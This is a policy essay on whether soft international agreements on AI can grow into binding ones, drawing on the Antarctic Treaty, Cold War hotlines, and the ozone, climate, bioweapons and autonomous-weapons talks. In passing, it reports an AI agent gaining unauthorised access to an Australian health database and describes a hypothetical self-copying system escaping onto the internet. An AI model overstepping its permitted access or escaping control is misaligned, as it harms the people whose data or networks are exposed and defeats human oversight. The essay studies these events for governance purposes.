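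*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a similar case. It supports crisis channels with Beijing but warns against letting the talks drift towards enforceable limits, because other countries could use American self-restraint to catch up. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention, which both began as talks. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the convention, but these failures are also an argument for better verification.

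The argument from self-government works best for harms that stay inside one country. An American legislature can decide how American hospitals use AI, but Australian voters have no say over how OpenAI trains its agents in California. After one of those agents got into an Australian health database, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese phoned Sam Altman to complain, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026). He could do little else. Rejecting a common rule can also leave weaker countries subject to the laws of stronger ones. Washington's November chip rule, for example, affects data centres in Malaysia and Brazil.

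The argument from competition is convincing against limits that only the United States would accept, but less so against limits that would bind China equally, as long as each government could check that the other was complying.

### Rivals who expect to remain rivals

In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an AI crisis. Without one, officials who had never spoken would have to find out during the crisis who had authority on the other side and whether to believe them.

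Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude from the two countries' maritime talks that such dialogues can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments benefit. The incident channel that the United States proposed in September had a narrow scope, since it left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

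War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) gives several reasons not to aim for a treaty. AI has civilian and military uses, so cheating is hard to detect, and governments are reluctant to disclose what their systems can do. They also do not know how much military advantage they would give up. The article instead recommends confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other's conduct.

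Nuclear diplomacy has had similar problems. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers the old treaty-based approach unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers". It sees modest progress outside formal arms control, partly because of shared concern about AI.

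Xi Jinping's remark in Shenzhen about managing disagreements fits this view, since he said the aim was "to prevent conflicts from escalating", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). But he was probably referring to the new chip rule, so the remark was partly a request for American restraint and has little bearing on AI safety. Global Times (2026) reported that he called for mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention later that day, at a meeting with Trump and Vladimir Putin.

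### How the Antarctic Treaty froze the claims

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

Twelve states, including all of these, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. The treaty leaves open who owns what. Article IV does two things instead:

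- It preserves every state's legal position. A claimant gives up nothing by joining, and a state that rejects the claim does not accept it by joining.
- It stops the competition. While the treaty is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken a claim.

In 1978, for example, a woman whom Argentina had flown to its Esperanza base gave birth to the first person known to have been born in Antarctica. Governments often cite settlement as evidence of sovereignty. Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, the birth added nothing to Argentina's claim, so Britain, which claims the same territory, had no need to respond.

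The Antarctic Treaty's standstill on territorial claims is binding. The treaty uses "shall" and has no end date, whereas the US-China tariff truce runs out in January. The standstill is also a good example of a managed dispute, because governments still print their claims on maps but the restraint has held. Britain and Argentina both remained in the treaty even when they fought a war over the Falkland Islands, north of the treaty area, in 1982.

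Several conditions helped the Antarctic Treaty manage the dispute over territorial claims without settling it. The claimants lost little by waiting, because Article IV protected their position and Antarctica contained little that anyone could profitably extract. The treaty also banned military bases and gave its main members the right to inspect any station at any time. Both superpowers preferred an open continent to one that the other might control.

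The standstill on Antarctic claims needed reinforcement once states began to consider mining. They negotiated rules for mining in the 1980s, abandoned them, and in 1991 adopted a protocol that prohibits it. The sovereignty dispute has also reached a UN commission, to which Australia and Argentina have both submitted data on the seabed off their Antarctic claims, although Australia asked the commission not to examine that part for the time being.

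Few of these conditions apply to advanced AI. A government that stopped its companies from training larger models could lose a valuable lead, and data centres are still harder to inspect than Antarctic stations. A freeze on training would therefore be much harder to keep. But the part of Article IV that preserves legal positions might be worth copying. Washington and Beijing could agree that reporting an AI incident is not an admission of responsibility and cannot be used to justify sanctions, which would remove one reason not to report.

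### What hotlines and rules at sea achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct text link the following year. War on the Rocks recounts that they used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In June 1967 Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and President Johnson used the link to explain why American aircraft were flying towards it. An AI incident channel would have to carry much the same message, that what looks like an attack is not one.

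The hotline had limits. In October 1973 the United States raised its nuclear alert level because it feared that Soviet troops would intervene in Egypt. A government can use a hotline to send an assurance quickly, but the other government may still not believe the assurance or change its plans.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as a frequently cited model for an AI channel. The centres operate round the clock, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended their role to cyber crises. Barack Obama sent Putin a warning about election interference on 31 October 2016, after much of the interference had happened.

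The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further than a hotline. American and Soviet crews had been harassing each other, and their ships sometimes collided. The agreement required ships to keep clear of one another and banned mock attacks, such as pointing guns at a passing vessel. The two navies met every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build.

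Serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to mid-1983, according to commonly cited American figures. The drop looks like a success, especially as the Soviet navy grew during that time. However, the figures are rough because they depend on what the US Navy considered serious. The end of the Vietnam War may also have helped reduce incidents.

The agreement also left open a dispute over when warships may pass through another country's territorial waters. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, and the two governments agreed on a common interpretation of the rules the following year.

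War on the Rocks lists the sea agreement as an example of confidence-building measures, which it defines as voluntary and non-binding. But the agreement contained binding rules about how captains should behave. These rules made incidents less likely, whereas a hotline is useful once an incident has happened, so the agreement is weaker evidence for a channel that only carries messages.

The US-China record is worse. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined its call. Beijing was treating contact as a favour it could withdraw, so the channel was least available at the tensest times. The governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen the hotline but have made little use of it since, according to UA.News'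 *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

Contacts have been steadier recently. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and UA.News reports that the governments plan to complete a memorandum on the subject. Global Times reports that the two militaries also held maritime safety talks in Shanghai the same week as the Shenzhen summit, so the new chip rule did not stop them from meeting.

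### An AI channel with no published threshold

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in advance on some events that required notice. A 1971 agreement required immediate notice of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and a 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile launch. Such thresholds make silence informative, because a government that receives no notice can ask why. The US-China AI channel has no published threshold, so neither government can tell from silence whether the other has nothing to report or has decided to withhold something.

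Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the breach of the Australian database had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stop taking them seriously, but with a high one they would miss early signs of trouble.

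A threshold would not be enough either. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. According to Channel 4 News, OpenAI's agent entered the Australian system in June, but OpenAI did not discover this until August and told the Australian government in September. A hotline could not have carried a warning in June.

The recipient would also have to believe the alert. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A captain can show that he does not intend to attack by turning his guns away, but a government might have to hand over an agent's logs, which could reveal how the model works.

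Beijing may not want to share bad news at all. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on China's handling of COVID-19, that the government would become secretive after a major security incident.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated line because existing ones fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Technical staff and agreed message formats could help with the first three. After 2022, resilience looks hardest to achieve. The governments could promise to keep the line open during political disputes and test it regularly, so that a refusal to answer would be obvious.

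### If the rivalry outgrows the channel

Critics can object that a channel without any restraint lets the rivalry grow. The Cold War gives them some support, since the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s while the hotline was in place. War on the Rocks accepts that the proposed AI channel would restrain neither country, and warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

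A simple calculation shows how far the objection holds. The expected number of dangerous misunderstandings in a year is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that a government misreads each one. With 20 incidents a year and a 1 in 100 chance, there would be one misunderstanding every five years on average. If a channel reduces the chance to 1 in 400, the rate falls to one every twenty years. But if incidents double every year, there will be 80 a year after two years, and the rate will return to one every five years.

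Supporters of the channel can reply that without it, 80 incidents would produce a misunderstanding roughly every fifteen months, and that a channel need not replace limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the sea agreement on 25 May 1972 and their first treaty limiting missile defences the next day. Much stronger measures may also be unavailable now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, according to VOA.

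The reply works for misunderstandings, but it is weaker for accidents that are dangerous even when everyone understands them. If a Chinese or American company lost control of a system that could keep copying itself across the internet, a prompt alert would give the other government time to defend its networks, but the system would still be loose. Preventing that would require limits on how companies build and test such systems, which the US government does not want to negotiate.

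## Whether soft agreements grow into binding ones

Defenders of soft commitments expect states that sign a weak agreement to eventually add the duty it left out, while critics expect the same governments to still be refusing that duty decades later.

Treaties on ozone, climate change and biological weapons each began without the obligation that states disagreed about most. States have since had between 34 and 54 years to add these obligations.

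*The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010) gives several good reasons to expect regimes (the rules and institutions that states build around a problem) to start weak and grow. Governments may need time to agree that a problem exists. When states signed a convention on air pollution in 1979, they disagreed about how serious acid rain was, so they agreed on monitoring and research. They later adopted detailed protocols on individual pollutants. Governments can also try a rule before they bind themselves to it. They first set up a voluntary system for exporters of hazardous chemicals to get the importing country's consent, then made getting consent a legal duty in 1998.

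Trust also takes time to build. By 1970 the European Court of Human Rights had issued only nine judgments, and many states had not accepted its compulsory jurisdiction. Forty years later it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year. But Bodansky and Diringer warn that such growth is not inevitable and that regimes sometimes move backwards.

### Ozone: two and a half years to the first cuts

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed states to research the ozone layer and exchange information about it. It did not require them to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in spray cans, refrigerators and foam that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. Two groups of governments disagreed about how to control CFCs, and each proposed a rule that would mostly burden the other. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFC spray cans, as they had largely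 done at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it already had and which left its producers room to grow.

The states that adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 deferred controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, but they also passed a resolution to resume negotiations and aim for a protocol in 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. In September 1987, states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts that they later tightened several times.

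| Decision | Main duties of industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut them by 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Cut CFCs by 50% from 1995 and 85% from 1997, and end them by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Cut CFCs by 75% from 1994 and end them by 1996; phase out HCFCs, a less harmful substitute, by 2030 |
| Montreal, 2007 | End almost all use of HCFCs by 2020 |
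| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs, a later substitute that harms the climate but not the ozone layer, by 85% by 2036 |

Developing countries that used few CFCs could start ten years later.

New science explains the tightening better than it explains the first cuts. The delegates in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use before they knew what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Within months, aircraft measurements and a review of the global data pointed to chlorine from CFCs, and halving their use no longer looked like enough.

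*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a statistical study of environmental treaties, reports that some companies that had lobbied against the Montreal Protocol also changed sides. They had developed profitable substitutes for CFCs, and by the early 1990s they wanted stricter rules because these would enlarge their market. A dialogue on CFCs would hardly have given them this incentive, because they needed to know that the old chemicals would become scarce.

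The protocol also put non-members at a disadvantage by prohibiting members from importing the controlled chemicals from them. This discouraged companies from moving CFC factories to countries without limits. Since the protocol came into force in 1989, another 151 states have joined. It is unclear how many joined because of the trade rules. The same study cites research attributing several countries' membership to the rules, but also an analysis in which Beron and colleagues dispute their effect.

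Money mattered to some of the largest countries that had not joined. China and India argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the new technology. In London in 1990, governments created a fund for poorer members, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Finally, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for a chemical the protocol already covers, and the decision binds even members that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state decides whether to ratify. In practice, members have made these adjustments to the schedule by consensus, but a state that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

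States have settled the dispute over CFCs, judging by their later behaviour. The European Community, which had resisted deep cuts, came to support a complete phase-out. In 2018 scientists noticed unexpected emissions of one banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and the emissions fell within about two years.

The ozone treaties are the best example of a soft agreement becoming a binding one, but the soft stage lasted only thirty months. States did most of the strengthening after they had accepted numerical cuts. The case is better evidence for starting with a modest binding rule and a way to tighten it than for starting with years of discussion.

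### Climate: who has to cut

The 1992 climate convention gave states "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every state had some responsibility for the climate, but the phrase did not specify how much more the rich ones had to do, or for how long. The convention listed the industrialised countries in Annex I. Biniaz points out that these countries had to pay for help to others, but their other duties differed only slightly from everyone else's.

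The 1997 Kyoto Protocol used that list to divide countries sharply. Annex I countries had to cut their emissions by an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, while the others took on essentially no new commitments. Biniaz considers this divide a major reason the United States stayed out and the cause of many years of wrangling.

Both camps could cite emissions data to support their position. According to IISD, developed countries had produced three quarters of all emissions to date, but by the early 2000s they produced only half of each year's emissions, and emissions in developing countries were growing twice as fast. In Bali in 2007, delegates discussed whether some developing countries should "graduate" to firmer duties. Many of those countries, especially the wealthier ones, refused.

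The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 avoided the question by letting countries set their own pledges, listed in one appendix for Annex I countries and another for the rest. The United States and China then agreed to add to the 1992 formula that responsibilities would differ "in light of different national circumstances", so a country's duties could grow as it became richer. The Paris Agreement of 2015 adopted this wording and did not mention the annexes.

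The Paris Agreement settled one part of the dispute. Every party must now submit a pledge to limit emissions every five years, and developing countries no longer claim that only rich ones have to act. But each government chooses how much to cut, by when and from which sources. Its target is not legally binding, and the compliance committee cannot impose penalties. Under the agreement, each new pledge "will" be more ambitious than the last, which is weaker than the "must" IISD uses.

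Countries have therefore still not settled how much each should cut its emissions. In 2019 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the pledges would lead to more than 3°C of warming. Its later estimates are lower but still well above the agreed limit. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

Sælen and Tørstad, writing for the research network Climate Strategies, describe a study that helps explain why the argument lasted so long. The researchers counted how often governments appealed to different ideas of fairness in documents from a three-year period before Paris. In more than 75% of their references to fairness, the United States, Australia, Canada and Russia argued that those most able to cut should do so. China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia mostly argued that those who had caused the problem should solve it. Among more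 than 160 parties, whether a country was on the Annex I list was the best predictor of its government's view, better than past emissions or ability to pay.

The climate convention's list of countries was supposed to reflect the state of the world in 1992, but countries outside it avoided binding cuts and so had a reason to defend it. Castro (2014) argues more generally that some kinds of preferential treatment create incentives that hinder broader and deeper cooperation later, and gives climate as an example. The ozone treaty also favoured developing countries, but it did so by giving them extra time, which eventually ran out. The climate convention instead put countries into categories and had no automatic way of moving them out.

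### Do vague pledges hide ambition?

Letting governments set their own targets might still work if they promised more than they would have accepted in a negotiation. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg, 2023) addresses part of this question by examining whether vague pledges were more or less ambitious than precise ones.

The first Paris pledges left much open to interpretation. Only 32 contained an absolute emissions target. Another 78 promised a cut relative to a forecast of what emissions would otherwise have been, 9 tied emissions to economic output, and 35 listed only policies. Tørstad and Wiborg scored the pledges on 20 features, such as which gases they covered and whether they depended on foreign aid. They measured each country's ambition by how much the world would warm if every country were equally ambitious, and the results ranged from 1.2°C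 to more than 5.1°C.

Across 148 countries, vaguer climate pledges were slightly less ambitious. An extra point on the simplest of three vagueness scores was associated with about 0.07°C more warming. But this result lost statistical significance when Tørstad and Wiborg used a stricter method to choose control variables, and it was weak or absent with the other two scores. The pattern was clearer in democracies, while in the most autocratic countries vaguer pledges were, if anything, slightly more ambitious.

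Tørstad and Wiborg think that governments promise less when they are unsure what they can deliver, especially if voters might punish them for failing. In an experiment, they asked 766 people in five democracies to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement if it had a 50% chance of meeting its target rather than a 20% chance. Increasing the promised emissions cut from 20% to 40% made them only about 6 points more likely to choose it.

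If the study is right, some vague pledges come from governments that lack information, and better data could lead to bolder promises. But the study cannot distinguish these governments from those that are vague on purpose. It also measures countries' promises rather than their actions, so it does not show whether soft pledges led to deeper cuts.

Governments have accepted binding cuts in one group of greenhouse gases through the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol. HFCs spread as replacements for the chemicals that the protocol was phasing out, so states added them to it in Kigali in 2016. Developing countries accepted cuts of 80% or 85% by the 2040s. The US Senate, which had opposed a treaty like Kyoto, approved the HFC cuts by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, with support from American companies that made the replacements. Governments agreed on binding targets for HFCs, where substitutes existed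 and the treaty already had a fund and trade rules, even though they could not agree on such targets for carbon dioxide.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 binds its members never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it includes no way to check whether they comply. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

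The harm from this omission soon became clear. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention approached verification gradually, as defenders of soft agreements would advise. In 1991 they asked experts whether verification was technically possible, and in 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By spring 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them.

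The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that the visits would expose the secrets of its companies and defence laboratories without catching cheats. Some developing countries objected for a different reason, because they wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the American delegation proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year without an agreement.

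From 2003, members met annually to discuss subjects such as laboratory security and disease surveillance and promote a common understanding of them. This facilitative process had a mandate much like that of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. It lasted for most of two decades without leading to new negotiations on verification.

In December 2022 members created a working group to strengthen the convention, and this time its mandate included verification and possible legally binding measures. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but gave it until the next review conference, due no later than 2027. The group works by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree even on a package whose main elements, including technical assistance and regular reviews of new science, were less contentious. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort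 to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The convention still has no verification system, so the dispute has gone unresolved for 54 years.

The same convention deferred a second issue, which states did resolve. Governments had originally discussed chemical and biological weapons together, but they split off the chemical ones and promised in the 1972 text to keep negotiating about them. Those negotiations led to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit military sites and commercial factories.

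Many of the same governments negotiated the chemical and biological weapons treaties, so differences in patience or trust cannot explain much of the contrast between them. Chemical weapons require large quantities of known substances, which inspectors can measure. But a laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria in the equipment it uses to make vaccines, and clean up quickly afterwards. The American chemical industry also helped design inspections it could accept, while drug companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets. Extra time helped mainly where states had a workable way to check compliance.

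### What happens beyond the famous cases

Three regimes are too few to show what usually happens. George Downs, who had argued that states keep treaties largely because treaties require little, examined a broader record with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000). Under this model, diplomats should admit every state, ask for little at first, decide by consensus, and count on repeated meetings to change what governments want. Downs and his co-authors found little support for it in the record of environmental regimes.

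The advice might fail. Suppose ten states discuss safety tests for AI models, and three would accept strict tests while seven would accept only weak ones. If all ten join at the start and decide by consensus, the most reluctant state can block every improvement. If the three begin alone with strict tests and admit only states that accept them, the tests stay strict, though most states are outside at first.

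The ozone treaty looks more like an agreement that began with few members and firm commitments, then expanded. Only 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the day it was adopted, and most members joined a treaty that already had numerical cuts. The climate convention, by contrast, had more than 150 signatures within two weeks of opening. However, governments may choose broad agreements with weak commitments when a problem is hard, so slow progress might be due to the problem rather than the agreement's design.

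*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* has far more cases, 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. It counts how often members amended each treaty and how many states joined after it came into force. Treaties that restricted trade changed more. For a treaty of average length and age, the paper's coefficients imply about 0.5 amendments with no trade provisions and about 1.3 with five that restrict trade. Each extra restriction was also associated with about 15% more states joining after the treaty came into force.

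Some of the other results fit neither side of the debate well. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms had no more amendments than those without, which does not fit the view that deeper cooperation depends on enforcement. Treaties with funds tended to have more members but, less certainly, fewer amendments. Trade restrictions made a difference only in treaties with a formal amendment procedure. The five weapons treaties in the sample were among those that changed least.

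These are correlations, and states may put trade restrictions into treaties they already intend to build on. Amendments also don't necessarily deepen a treaty, although the researchers read a random sample of 183 and judged that about 90% clearly or probably improved environmental governance. More importantly here, the study treats each protocol as a separate treaty. It doesn't count a strong protocol as progress for the framework convention that preceded it, so it cannot show how often that route succeeds.

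Nobody seems to have counted how often soft agreements grow into binding ones. A count would need a list of every point that negotiators deferred or softened, including those that never came up again, and a record of what became of each. Treaty collections contain only the agreements that states reached, so they omit talks that ended in a communiqué and seldom record what a delegation proposed but failed to get.

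People remember and write about successes more than failures, which makes the gap worse. Suppose negotiators deferred 100 disputed duties and later adopted 10 of them. If historians wrote about 8 of the 10 successes but only 4 of the 90 failures, a reader would find 12 cases and conclude that two thirds of deferrals work, when the true share was one in ten. Among real treaties, diplomats know the Montreal Protocol well, but fewer have heard of the 1950 convention on protecting birds, which its members have never amended.

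Bodansky and Diringer chose most of their examples to show how regimes grow, so their list has this bias too. It shows that soft agreements can become binding and suggests how, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is. A government that cites ozone as a reason to be patient about AI is relying on the most successful known case.

### Which of ozone's conditions the AI talks have

Ozone differed from climate and biological weapons in several ways at once, so one success is not enough to tell which differences were essential. The Kigali cuts and the chemical weapons treaty provide some further evidence, since states agreed to binding rules in both cases after failing on closely related problems. Both had industry support and targets that outsiders could check.

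| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Biological weapons | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence of the harm | From 1985, with the cause established soon after | Strong, but the damage builds over decades | Secret programmes are hard to detect | Some serious incidents, but no agreed danger threshold |
| Substitutes that industry could sell | Yes, within a few years | Few in the 1990s, many now | Does not apply, since the main problem is inspection | None for the most capable models |
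| A cost for staying out | Trade restrictions | None in the UN treaties | None | None tied to a safety rule |
| Money for poorer members | A dedicated fund from 1990 | Large promises and long disputes over payment | Little | A proposed fund, still undecided |
| Tightening without unanimity | Two-thirds vote | No | No | No rule to tighten |
| US position | Pressed for controls | In and out of the agreements | Rejected the 2001 draft | Opposes global governance |

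The AI talks most resemble the ozone talks in how concentrated the industry is. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a few now design the most advanced AI chips and train the largest models. A rule would need to cover only a few firms at first, which makes enforcement easier but does not give those firms a reason to want the rule. CFC producers could sell substitutes to the same customers, but an AI company that agreed not to build a more capable model would have no obvious way to replace the lost business, unless customers came to pay more for models that had passed a common safety test.

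Washington already restricts trade in chips, but China cannot regain access to the best American ones by accepting a safety rule. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could escape trade restrictions by joining the treaty and accepting its cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals. Macron's proposal to make market access depend on safety principles is closer to that design.

The AI talks also lack a mandate to negotiate binding controls by a target date. The ozone negotiators had one on the day they failed to agree on such controls in Vienna. The Seoul ministers had a date but no such mandate, and the Global Dialogue is allowed to hold discussions but not negotiations. Governments could change this at the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, but they would need either American consent or a willingness to proceed without it.

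A new AI agreement on biological weapons would face the old problem of verifying compliance. Dario Amodei's proposal to prohibit the use of AI to develop these weapons would add little to what the 1972 convention already forbids states to do. The new part would be checking what advanced models can do. Testing a model may be easier than inspecting a laboratory, because examiners can ask it the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers. But companies would have to give outsiders access to their most valuable systems, and when the United States rejected inspections in 2001, one reason it gave was the fear of exposing company secrets.

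## Whether further talks weaken the pressure for a treaty

Governments that dislike a rule will usually accept more talks about it. The talks let them appear cooperative and may also weaken the demand for a rule, because supporters who are preparing for another meeting have a reason not to try anything else. The talks on autonomous weapons are a good test of this because they have run in Geneva since 2014, longer than any other intergovernmental talks on a use of AI.

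An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Whoever activates it may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator picks the target remotely. Opponents argue that machines will never be able to follow the laws of war, while advocates think autonomous weapons could be useful without breaking those laws, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*.

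### Six mandates, from "discuss" to "elaborate"

The talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that the superpowers and their allies weakened while negotiating it. The treaty has 128 members, which make decisions by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the talks began as informal meetings and then moved to a Group of Governmental Experts, which the members set up in 2016.

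| Decided | Task | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology | One informal meeting, repeated in 2015 and 2016 | Reports on the discussions |
| 2016 | Explore and agree on possible recommendations | Renewed from year to year | Eleven guiding principles, adopted in 2019 |
| 2019 | Clarify, consider and develop parts of a framework | Until the end of 2021 | No agreed proposals |
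| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures | Ten days in 2022, then another year | No decision to negotiate |
| 2023 | Consider and formulate elements of an instrument | Until the end of 2026, preferably 2025 | Elements adopted by consensus in September 2026 |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature | Two years | Due in 2028 |

The experts' mandates have changed more in what they must produce than in the verbs used. In 2021 they had to "elaborate" only "possible measures", according to a UN document (2022), which could have meant guidance on good practice. Under the 2023 mandate, quoted in a UN document (2025), they had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they have to produce the instrument itself.

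A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted one. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the weapons experts still don't know whether their text will be a treaty.

Many of the same governments resisted each time. In 2018 the United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked the treaty talks that a majority wanted, according to The Independent's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting*. The experts settled for ten "possible guiding principles", which became eleven the next year. Under one of them, humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign against these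 weapons, complained to Fox Business that such language wasn't binding. The principle also required little change from governments, since they weren't proposing to hold machines accountable.

In 2021 the experts had reportedly made progress, but Russia and other opponents stopped them from submitting a report on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the idea received little support.

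The group's 2023 mandate was the first to last three years. The Government of the Netherlands, whose diplomat chaired the group, welcomed the longer term as a chance to concentrate. A few weeks earlier, 164 states had supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, which takes decisions by vote. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that the long mandate was meant to keep the subject from developing in the Assembly. The coalition offered no internal documents as evidence. The Assembly still held two days of consultations on the subject in May 2025, but it did not start negotiations.

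### The decision of 21 November 2026

According to a UN transcript, the experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that they had finished their elements on time and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. Reaching consensus meant weakening the text. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it at a Geneva session and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reported. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still described the elements as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

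Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the November review conference launch those negotiations, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. They wanted a treaty within a year. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners had asked for the same timetable and for a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

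Russia led the opposition. It argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and it delayed the start of the conference by demanding limits on the role of the European Union and non-governmental organisations, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. Disputes over procedure later forced the president to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators spent the last night on a few words, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

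The United States also opposed a binding treaty. RBC-Ukraine reported that its delegates noted that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of weapons that week, but that Washington wanted the next stage to take five years. But diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were looking for a text everyone could accept, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*.

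Julien Thöni of Switzerland, the conference president, told reporters that some delegations refused to have the word "negotiate" in the mandate (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The members agreed on "elaborate" instead and gave the experts two years. The experts may also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

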